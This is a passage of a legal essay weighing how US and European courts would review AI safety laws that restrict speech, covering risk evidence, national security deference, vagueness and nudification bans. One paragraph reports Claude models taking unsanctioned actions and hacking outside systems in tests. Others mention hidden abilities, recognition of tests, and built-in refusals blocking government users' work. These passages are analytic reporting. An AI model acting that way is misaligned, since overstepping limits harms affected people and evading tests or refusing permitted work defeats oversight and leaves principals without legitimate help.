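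### Gravity discounted by improbability

American courts once used a test that seems suited to rare catastrophes. In 1949 a jury convicted Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government, though they had not attempted it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions 6–2 in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). The lead opinion adopted Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which courts ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech.

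Hand's formula works like an expected-loss calculation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people counts as 10,000 deaths, ten times the certain loss of 1,000 lives. If a judge accepts those figures, even a severe restriction on model outputs about viruses looks reasonable.

The formula's weakness is that a grave enough harm can make up for almost any lack of probability. Overthrowing the government is about the gravest harm possible, so the formula gave little protection to the people who most needed it. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and objected that nobody had proved they were dangerous. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Court limited such prosecutions to advocacy of action rather than abstract doctrine. *Brandenburg* then required that lawbreaking be both imminent and likely, so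 prosecutors can no longer rely on the gravity of a harm to make up for its remoteness.

The Court has never formally overruled *Dennis*, and it used Hand's formula again in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). A judge had forbidden newspapers to report a murder suspect's confession before trial. The justices weighed the gravity and probability of an unfair trial and struck down the order, because the judge had only speculated about the effect of the publicity and had not shown that milder measures would fail. A government trying to block the release of model weights could cite this case for the formula. It would still have to overcome the strong presumption against prior restraints and present evidence of both the gravity and the probability of the harm.

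### Precaution and forecasts in Europe

The closest European equivalent is the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has settled whether it exists. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a drug company challenged an EU ban on feeding an antibiotic to farm animals. EU lawmakers feared that the practice would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people, but the EU's scientific committee advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The court upheld the ban. It ruled that the EU could act before the risk was fully apparent, but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Lawmakers could also depart from the committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

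*Pfizer* concerned a company's business and property, not its speech. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so precautionary reasoning easily fits most of its duties. A court would have to decide whether that reasoning can also support a rule that restricts what people can read, and it might well ask for better evidence.

Germany's Constitutional Court adjusts how closely it examines a legislature's forecast. In its *Codetermination* judgment (1979), on a law giving employees seats on company boards, it described three levels of review. A judge may look only for an obvious error, ask whether the forecast is tenable, or examine its substance intensively. The choice depends on the subject, how reliable a prediction can be, and the importance of the rights at stake. The court applied the middle level to this law and accepted parliament's forecast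 that companies would continue to function.

The court had been much stricter in the *Pharmacy* judgment (1958). Bavaria limited the number of pharmacies because it feared that competition would lead to careless sales of medicines. The judges examined the evidence themselves, including experience in countries without such limits, and rejected Bavaria's forecast. Both cases concerned economic freedoms. A German court reviewing a heavy restriction on speech would probably apply scrutiny closer to that in *Pharmacy*, though the legislature's case would be helped by the fact that AI progress cannot be predicted reliably.

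In 2010 the same court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted Germany to stop experiments at the CERN particle accelerator because she thought they might create black holes and destroy the Earth. The judges held that, however great the feared damage, she still had to show at least a conceivable connection between the experiments and the disaster. She was asking the state to act, whereas an AI developer would be asking it to stop acting, but the reasoning limits how far the severity of a feared harm can make up for a lack of evidence in both cases.

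Of the European examples, only *Animal Defenders* comes from free speech law. The Strasbourg court upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising after broadcasters had refused a campaign group's advertisement. The government argued that without the ban, rich groups would buy influence over public debate. It could hardly prove this from British experience, because the ban had been in place since British commercial television began.

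The Strasbourg court treated the ban as a "general measure", a rule that applies to a whole class of cases whatever their facts. It considered how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the need for the rule, and how easily people could abuse a milder one. The more convincing the general justification, the less weight the court gave to hardship in the particular case. It gave strong weight to reviews of the ban by several official bodies and to Parliament's decision, with support from all parties, to keep it. The eight dissenting judges objected that a thorough debate does not make a restriction necessary. They also pointed out that the court had ruled against a similar Swiss ban in 2001.

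*Animal Defenders* is probably the most useful precedent for a European government defending an AI safety law, because it lets courts give weight to parliamentary work that a government can do in advance. It would help much less if parliament passed the law within a week of an alarming news story.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy's formula for the final balancing stage includes the quality of the evidence as a separate factor. For a rule that protects safety (*i*) and restricts speech (*j*), it is:

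$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \times W_i \times R_i}{I_j \times W_j \times R_j}$$

- $W_{i,j}$ is the weight of safety relative to speech in this case. Safety prevails above 1 and speech prevails below 1.
- $I_i$ is how seriously safety would suffer without the rule, and $I_j$ is how seriously the rule restricts speech.
- $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the abstract weights of safety and speech, meaning their general importance apart from this case.
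- $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

Alexy grades $I$ and $W$ as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are certain, ½ if they are plausible, and ¼ if they are not evidently false.

Suppose a refusal mandate is meant to prevent a mass killing, but the evidence that models add to the danger is weak. Safety gets 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4. The mandate would certainly block some lawful answers, a moderate restriction on an equally important right, so speech gets 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. Dividing 4 by 8 gives 0.5, so the rule fails. Better evidence that raised reliability to ½ would bring the result to 1, and the rule would survive because Alexy leaves ties to the legislature. Certainty would bring the result to 2, and the rule would also survive.

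Changing the severity of the restriction shows how much evidence different kinds of rule would need:

| Restriction on speech | Reliability ¼ | Reliability ½ | Reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1), such as a short disclosure | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Moderate (2), such as a narrow refusal mandate | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4), such as a ban on a general chatbot | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

On these numbers, a government could defend a disclosure duty with weak evidence but would need near certainty for a ban. That seems sensible, and it avoids the main fault of *Dennis*, because the formula caps the seriousness of any catastrophe at 4. But the cap means that an accident killing a hundred people may get the same score as human extinction. The formula also has no separate term for probability. If scientists were certain that a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, a judge would have to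 decide whether to treat that as reliable evidence or as a minor danger.

Critics object that the numbers only make a judgment look precise. A judge who calls the mandate a serious restriction instead of a moderate one halves the result, and the formula doesn't show which grade is right. The result also depends on the scale. If the three grades were 1, 2 and 3, the tie in the example would become 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75, and the rule would fail. Justice Scalia similarly complained in 1988 that balancing was like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

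Alexy answers that the numbers illustrate an argument and that judges must still give reasons for each grade. This is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist, since a judge who uses it has to say whether a law failed because the danger was small or because the evidence was weak. But his answer does not justify the arithmetic, which courts rarely attempt.

### The evidence available in late 2026

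A judge assessing the danger today would probably start with the developers' own reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its conclusions in words. For example, it rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, and calls one severe form of unknown misalignment "very unlikely". It also concedes that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's overall rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

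Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

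In May, METR had reached a similar split verdict on a different danger, models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. One problem was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

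A developer challenging a safety law would quote METR's conclusions, and the state would quote its criticisms. The October review would help the state more than the developer. If the risk is low mainly because current models are not capable enough, the finding of low risk may not hold for the next model. But the review does not prove that the next model will be dangerous, which is what a court following *Brown* would want to know.

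Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. A court could order a company to produce such material confidentially, but legislators may have to vote without it. Disclosure duties could therefore help a state build the record it needs for stricter rules later.

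Firmer evidence shows that models sometimes act outside their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Under *Turner*, a state could cite these incidents to show that loss of control is more than conjecture. But they were far from catastrophic and happened in conditions that ordinary users do not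 have.

The evidence on biological weapons is more directly relevant to a refusal mandate. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. After eight weeks, the two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. This result could badly damage a state's case in an American court. If a chatbot adds nothing to an internet search, a law that restricts only chatbots has the same gap as California's law on video games, which did not cover cartoons.

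*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains the result differently. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the language model group who started one task had passed its planning stage, but only 12 finished, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, partly because the models gave bad advice. Up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, which suggests that a new trial could find a larger effect, though no one has run one yet.

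Developers also have their own evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Amodei that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. An attempt shows that someone may want a model's help with such weapons, but not that the model could have provided it.

### When experts disagree

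Scientists draw different conclusions from this record. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. But many scientists think current precautions are sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

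An American court applying strict scrutiny would probably count this disagreement against the state. Scientists signed briefs on both sides of *Brown*, and *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?*, by Pollard Sacks, Bushman and Anderson, compared the signers' expertise to argue that California's supporters knew more about the subject. Anderson was hardly neutral, since California had relied mainly on his research. Scalia did not try to decide which group was better qualified, because the state would lose if the science was unsettled.

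A state defending a narrow refusal mandate could distinguish *Brown* because psychologists disputed whether games caused any aggression at all, whereas nobody doubts that working instructions help a person make a weapon. The dispute over AI is about how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find and do. A trial in which novices with a 2026 model clearly outperformed novices with a search engine would be the state's best evidence on that point. Judges may also defer to security officials on such questions.

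Under *Turner*, the state could win with the evidence it has now. A legislature that had heard from both groups of scientists could reasonably believe the more worried group, and a judge would not decide which group was right. But *Turner* would apply only if the court treated the mandate as content-neutral, which is unlikely for a law about what a model may explain.

The EU courts in Luxembourg would let the EU follow the more worried scientists if it explained why, as it did in *Pfizer*. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg would look for signs that parliament had considered the sceptics' evidence and the burden on legitimate users. A German court would allow for uncertainty at the time the law was passed, but it can require parliament to revise a law if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. If better trials kept showing that chatbots gave novices no advantage, a refusal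 mandate that was valid in 2026 could become unconstitutional.

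## Deference to governments on national security

American courts defer to the government's predictions of harm when a law concerns national security and foreign affairs. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court made California bear the risk of uncertain evidence about violent video games. But a year earlier, it had upheld a federal restriction on speech largely because Congress and the State Department predicted that the speech would help terrorists. A government could present several kinds of AI rule as national security and foreign affairs laws.

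### Advice to terrorist groups

The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned the federal crime of knowingly giving "material support," including training and expert advice, to a foreign group that the US government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The ban also covered legal expertise for negotiating peace agreements, according to Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations*.

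In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, the government argued that the material support law regulated conduct and asked for intermediate scrutiny. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that standard because whether the group broke the law depended on what it said to the PKK. The law made it a crime to teach the PKK a specific skill, but not to share general knowledge. The Court applied a more demanding standard, without calling it strict scrutiny, and still upheld the law 6–3.

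The evidence consisted mostly of predictions. Congress had found that terrorist groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution helps them commit it, and a State Department official supported this in a sworn statement. Roberts reasoned that free training could release money for weapons, that the PKK could use peace talks to gain time to rearm, and that American help would anger Turkey, an ally. The Court did not require evidence that training in international law had ever contributed to an attack. Roberts wrote that the executive's view of the facts was "entitled to deference", partly because few judges "begin the day with briefings" about new threats (reprinted in Blackman, 2010, *The First Amendment and National Security in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*).

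Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would have limited the crime to speakers who knew or intended that their help would assist terrorist acts. He also objected that Congress had never made a judgment about these particular activities. *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a post on the legal blog Now Without Hesitation, agrees and adds that the State Department official had not specifically discussed training in dispute resolution either. This objection is serious because it means the Court deferred without a specific judgment about these activities from either Congress or the official.

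Roberts did set limits. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups*, he wrote that the ruling did not imply the government could ban independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists, or extend the same ban to support for domestic groups.

### TikTok and foreign control

In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, to separate from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, or leave the US market. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), all nine justices upheld the law two days before it took effect. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the forced sale, and applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the law content-neutral.

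The government defended the law by arguing that China might use TikTok to collect Americans' personal data and might secretly change which videos they saw. The Court relied only on the first argument. The second concerned what people watch, so relying on it could have triggered strict scrutiny.

The Court acknowledged that it had no evidence of China having used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data. It accepted Congress's prediction anyway, citing *Turner*, the cable television case. Valeska finds this kind of deference defensible but argues that the Court also compressed the rest of intermediate scrutiny:

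- It barely considered milder measures, such as storing the data in the United States under outside audits, or a general privacy law like the EU's.
- It gave little weight to the fact that Congress had left similar risks alone, including Chinese shopping apps and companies that sell personal data.
- It never properly measured what 170 million people would lose if TikTok closed or changed hands.

Defenders of the ruling can reply that foreign control made the case special. The Court called its analysis narrow and said that TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary justified singling it out. Valeska accepts that this reading is possible. Foreign control explains why the justices believed the prediction and tolerated a law aimed at one company, but it doesn't explain why they said so little about alternatives. A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,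 had examined the audit plan more closely and accepted the government's view that it could not reliably monitor TikTok's compliance.

President Trump then postponed enforcement for a year through a series of executive orders. In January 2026 TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. Valeska thinks the delay undermines the claim that only an immediate break from ByteDance would be enough. But a different president had signed the law, so the delay is weak evidence of how urgent Congress considered the danger in 2024.

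### Banning a broadcaster in Europe

In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ministers from the member states, acting as the Council of the EU, suspended broadcasts by several Russian state channels. One channel, RT France, challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it in *RT France v. Council* (2022) after applying Article 52(1) of the Charter step by step.

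The court found a legal basis for the ban in the EU's foreign policy powers. It held that the ban respected the essence of free expression because it was temporary and RT France could still do research and interviews. It also accepted that protecting public order and security from a propaganda campaign was a legitimate aim. To decide whether the ban was necessary, the judges considered warning banners and a ban on particular content, but they thought banners would do too little and filtering a rolling news channel was impractical. They found that the aim outweighed the harm to RT France. RT France appealed, but the case ended without a ruling from the Court of Justice.

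The General Court examined alternatives more openly than the US Supreme Court did in *TikTok*, but it gave less protection to RT France's opinions. The Supreme Court avoided the argument about manipulated content, while the General Court upheld a ban meant to stop the channel from justifying a war. The General Court reviewed examples of the channel's programmes but required little proof that they affected viewers. An American court would probably have treated such a ban as viewpoint discrimination, and *Lamont*, the case about the *Peking Review*, would have supported the viewers.

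European governments also lose security cases. In *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. Netherlands* (1995), Dutch authorities seized a magazine issue containing an internal security service report, but the staff reprinted the issue and sold about 2,500 copies. As in the *Spycatcher* case, the Strasbourg court ruled against the government because the information was already public.

### Secret evidence

A prediction is harder to contest when the government withholds the evidence for it. US judges sometimes read classified material that the government's opponent cannot see. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell wind farms near a naval training site. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

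The government filed classified evidence against TikTok too, but the Supreme Court said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see the classified evidence.

European courts put more pressure on governments to disclose evidence. In *Commission v. Kadi* (2013), on sanctions against a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism, the Court of Justice required a solid factual basis for the accusations. If an authority withholds its evidence even from the judges, the judges must decide without it. In *A. v. United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court accepted a system in which security-cleared lawyers read secret evidence for terrorism suspects. But because those lawyers could not freely consult the suspects afterwards, the court required the government to tell each suspect enough to answer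 the accusations. Those suspects were in detention, so courts might require less disclosure to an AI company facing a fine.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Two American courts reached opposite results in 2026 in a dispute over an AI developer's limits on military use of its models. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

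On February 26, 2026, Amodei publicly refused to drop them. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department then formally designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

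On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. A department memo had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin cited *Holder* for the rule that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but found that the measures went far beyond what a hypothetical risk of sabotage could justify. They reached agencies with no security role and business unrelated to the military. Her reasoning here resembles a European judgment on necessity.

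Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the parallel case, objected that Lin gave too little weight to military needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

The second case concerned only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion. The court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control of military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Congress had built a version of the necessity test into the statute, which requires the department to determine in writing that "less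 intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's main argument, which was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without reprisal and the department acted only when contract talks collapsed. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, and she did not rule on the speech claim.

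The two rulings are partly compatible, because Lin reviewed much broader measures. But the judges read the same history differently. Lin noted that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute had reached the press, and she required the government to prove it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit's timeline shows that general advocacy did not provoke the department, but public criticism of the department could still have made its response harsher.

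The most important difference between the rulings for AI safety law is how they treated refusals. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of a security risk because they had sometimes stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Neither court had to decide whether training a model to refuse is itself protected speech.

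On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. In Europe, a directive on defence procurement lets governments exclude a supplier that they find is not reliable enough to rule out security risks, and they may base that finding on protected sources. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, may therefore go too far in suggesting that the fight could not take this shape in Europe. The supplier could still argue that the exclusion was disproportionate.

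### Which AI rules could claim this deference

Export controls on model weights have the best claim to deference. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. A ban on sending weights to a named foreign military resembles the law in *Holder*, which covered help for particular foreign groups, whereas posting weights online is closer to the independent speech that Roberts distinguished from such help. The Biden rule avoided that problem by exempting published weights.

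The government could rely on *TikTok* to defend limits on foreign models that run on the developer's servers abroad, because users' questions may reveal as much about them as their videos do. This argument about data collection mostly fails when an American downloads a Chinese model and runs it on their own computer, since no data needs to leave that computer. The government would then have to show that the model contained hidden malicious functions, which is a security argument, or argue that its answers spread propaganda, which would require the Court to accept the reasoning it avoided in *TikTok*.

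Officials who know how nuclear weapons work can test a model's answers better than its developer can, but if the evaluation is classified, they may be unable to tell the developer why the model failed. If they blocked the model's release because of that failure, an American court would probably give their technical judgment considerable weight. The developer would still need to know roughly which ability caused the failure, both to contest the decision and to fix the model. A statute could let security-cleared lawyers and engineers see the rest of the evidence.

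A state legislature could not easily claim the same deference. *Holder* and *TikTok* rested on the federal government's responsibility for foreign affairs and its access to intelligence, and states have neither. Montana banned TikTok in 2023, partly to stop Chinese spying. A federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect, finding that it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny and that Montana had no authority over foreign policy. Just over a year later, the Supreme Court upheld the federal law based on a similar argument about data. California could still defend an AI law as a public safety measure, but it would have to prove the danger under the ordinary standards.

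The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The Commission would therefore probably have to defend an order under the Act on public safety grounds, while a national government could invoke national security.

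## Vague and overbroad rules and their chilling effects

A state that cannot claim deference on national security may lose in court because of how its law is worded, even if the danger is real. A developer can argue that nobody can tell what the law forbids, or that it forbids far too much. American courts treat these as separate defects, vagueness and overbreadth. European courts consider unclear wording when they ask whether a restriction is "prescribed by law", and excessive reach mostly when they ask whether the restriction is necessary.

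### Attacking a law before anyone pays a fine

A law is vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. The constitutional guarantee of due process forbids vagueness in any law, but American judges demand more precision when a law restricts speech. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on showing minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online, partly because it was unclear what those words covered.

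A law is overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately restrict. Even a clearly worded law, such as a ban on all AI-generated pictures of politicians, can be overbroad. Overbreadth doctrine is unusual because it lets challengers whose own speech the state could lawfully punish rely on the rights of other people whom the law would silence.

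A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because they fear a penalty. It is the main reason courts allow overbreadth challenges, and it also helps companies sue before a law is enforced against them. In 1988, the Supreme Court let booksellers challenge a Virginia law before any prosecution because self-censorship was itself an injury. A challenger still needs a credible threat of enforcement, not just general unease.

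*United States v. Hansen* (2023) made overbreadth harder to prove. Helaman Hansen had taken money from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. He argued that the ban on encouraging illegal immigration would also punish someone who told an undocumented relative to stay. Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, avoided that result by reading the ban narrowly. She also required realistic examples of unconstitutional uses, and noted that Hansen could not name one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years. Justice Jackson objected that ordinary people would see only the statute's broad words and keep quiet.

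An AI company challenging a new law would find it even harder than Hansen did to give examples of the law restricting protected speech, because the law has no enforcement history. But a federal judge has less freedom to uphold a state AI law by reading it narrowly than with a federal law, since state courts have the final say on what state law means.

### "Prescribed by law" in Europe

The Strasbourg court set out the European test in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). People must be able to find the law and, with legal advice if necessary, foresee its consequences to a reasonable degree. The court accepts that many laws need open terms to keep up with events. It expects more of businesses than of individuals. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it held that a commercial news site could have foreseen its liability for readers' comments, even though Estonian law on the point was unsettled.

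This tolerance has limits. In *Hashman and Harrup v. United Kingdom* (1999), a court had ordered two people who disrupted a fox hunt not to behave in ways most citizens would consider wrong. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the order was too vague for them to know what to avoid. India's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about a ban on "grossly offensive" online messages in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015).

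European courts may accept an open-ended term in a law but still reject the pressure it puts on companies. France's Avia law required platforms to remove "manifestly" illegal posts within 24 hours, and the Constitutional Council objected mainly to the pressure this created rather than to the word "manifestly". Platforms had to meet the deadline without a court's help, however many reports arrived at once, and risked a criminal fine for their first mistake. Parliament had tried to soften this by linking intent to whether the platform had examined the post in a "proportionate and necessary" way, but the Council could not tell what that provision meant. An unclear defence can lead platforms to remove as many lawful posts as an unclear ban would.

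The copyright rule in *Poland v. Parliament and Council* had open wording too, since it required platforms to make "best efforts" to keep protected works off their sites. The Luxembourg court upheld it because of its safeguards:

- Platforms had to keep lawful uploads available, including quotations and parodies.
- They had to act only on relevant and necessary information from copyright owners.
- They did not have to block material if recognising it as unlawful required their own legal assessment.
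- Users could complain, have a person review the decision, and go to court.

The copyright rule required platforms only to make their best efforts at blocking, but it required them to succeed in protecting lawful uploads. A refusal mandate for AI models would be much safer from legal challenge in Europe if it were structured the same way.

### Systemic, catastrophic and reasonable

The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", if they can spread at scale. This definition would be far too open-ended for a ban on speech, but it is easier to defend as a trigger for testing and documentation, because a company that misjudges the term has usually failed to document something rather than published something illegal. The voluntary code of practice narrows the definition by naming four risks that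 developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. "Harmful manipulation" is the least precise of the four and the closest to speech.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is tighter, because it sets numerical thresholds for deaths and damage and excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere. The developer must still predict whether its model would "materially contribute" to such an event. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes that involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, a phrase judges had to apply to an imagined typical version of a crime. The Court added that risk standards are usually constitutional when applied to what someone actually did. A duty to respond to a failed safety test would meet that condition, but a penalty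 for misjudging how strangers might use a model would be closer to the rule in *Johnson*.

"Reasonable" mitigation is the least vulnerable of these terms to a vagueness challenge in either system, because courts have applied reasonableness standards to doctors, drivers and manufacturers for generations. But AI developers have no long-settled professional practice to consult, so a cautious developer may treat the strictest competitor's filters as the legal minimum.

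Thresholds remove only part of this uncertainty. A developer can calculate whether its training run exceeded 10^26 operations, and so whether SB 53 applies, but it cannot tell from that number what an adequate safety framework contains. Regulators can explain that in guidance, though the European Commission describes its guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. Guidance can also arrive late. The Commission's draft guidelines on the nudification ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

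xAI's vagueness claim against AB 2013, California's law on training data, failed to get the law suspended, as did its speech claim. The claim was always going to be difficult, because the law lists the topics a summary must cover, and both xAI and its competitors had managed to post one. The real uncertainty is how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, which makes compliance awkward but leaves no doubt about the subject. xAI would have a better argument if California punished it for a summary as detailed as those the state had accepted from others.

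### Two bans on nudification

Minnesota and the EU have banned AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. The Minnesota legislature passed its ban with one vote against. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that xAI's Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after an image-editing feature appeared, including 23,000 that seemed to show children. Most of the disputes concern which images a ban covers and what a company must do to avoid liability, rather than whether the harm is real.

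| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Website operators, software developers and others who let people make the images | Companies that put AI systems on the market, and organisations or professionals that use them to make the images |
| What it covers | Realistic images or video showing an intimate part that the original did not show | Realistic images, video or audio of a person's intimate parts or sexual activity; AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
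| Main exceptions | Tools that require technical skill from the user | Explicit consent from adults; cartoonish images; edits that do not increase exposure; some medical uses |
| Penalty | Up to $500,000 per violation; victims can also sue | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Status | On hold since October 2, 2026 | In effect since December 2, 2026 |

The EU ban separates tools built for nudification from general image generators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, prohibits the sale of a general tool only if the forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art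 and demonstrably work. A professional user breaks the ban only by using a tool for the purpose of making such images. Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine for small companies is the lower of the two amounts, and Kitson adds that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers.

Minnesota's ban is shorter and gives companies less protection. The definition of "nudify" quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) does not mention consent. The memorandum also mentions no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions, though mentioning one would have helped the state's case. xAI argues that a company could break the law without meaning any harm. According to Gizmodo, xAI says the ban could cover shirtless men, swimwear and satire, and gives the example of an AI image of the politicians JB Pritzker and Chris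 Christie as sumo wrestlers.

Minnesota answers that the ban covers only images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown, which it thinks excludes parody. That would exclude the picture of sumo wrestlers if nobody would believe it was real, but a realistic picture of a shirtless man is harder to exclude if the state counts his chest as an intimate part. The state also argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect much of what the ban covers, such as sexual images of children and obscenity, and that xAI offered no evidence of how common the lawful uses are. After *Hansen*, that is a strong reply to an overbreadth claim. The estimate of 3 million images supports the state's argument less than it seems to, because "sexualised" is a broader term than "nudified".

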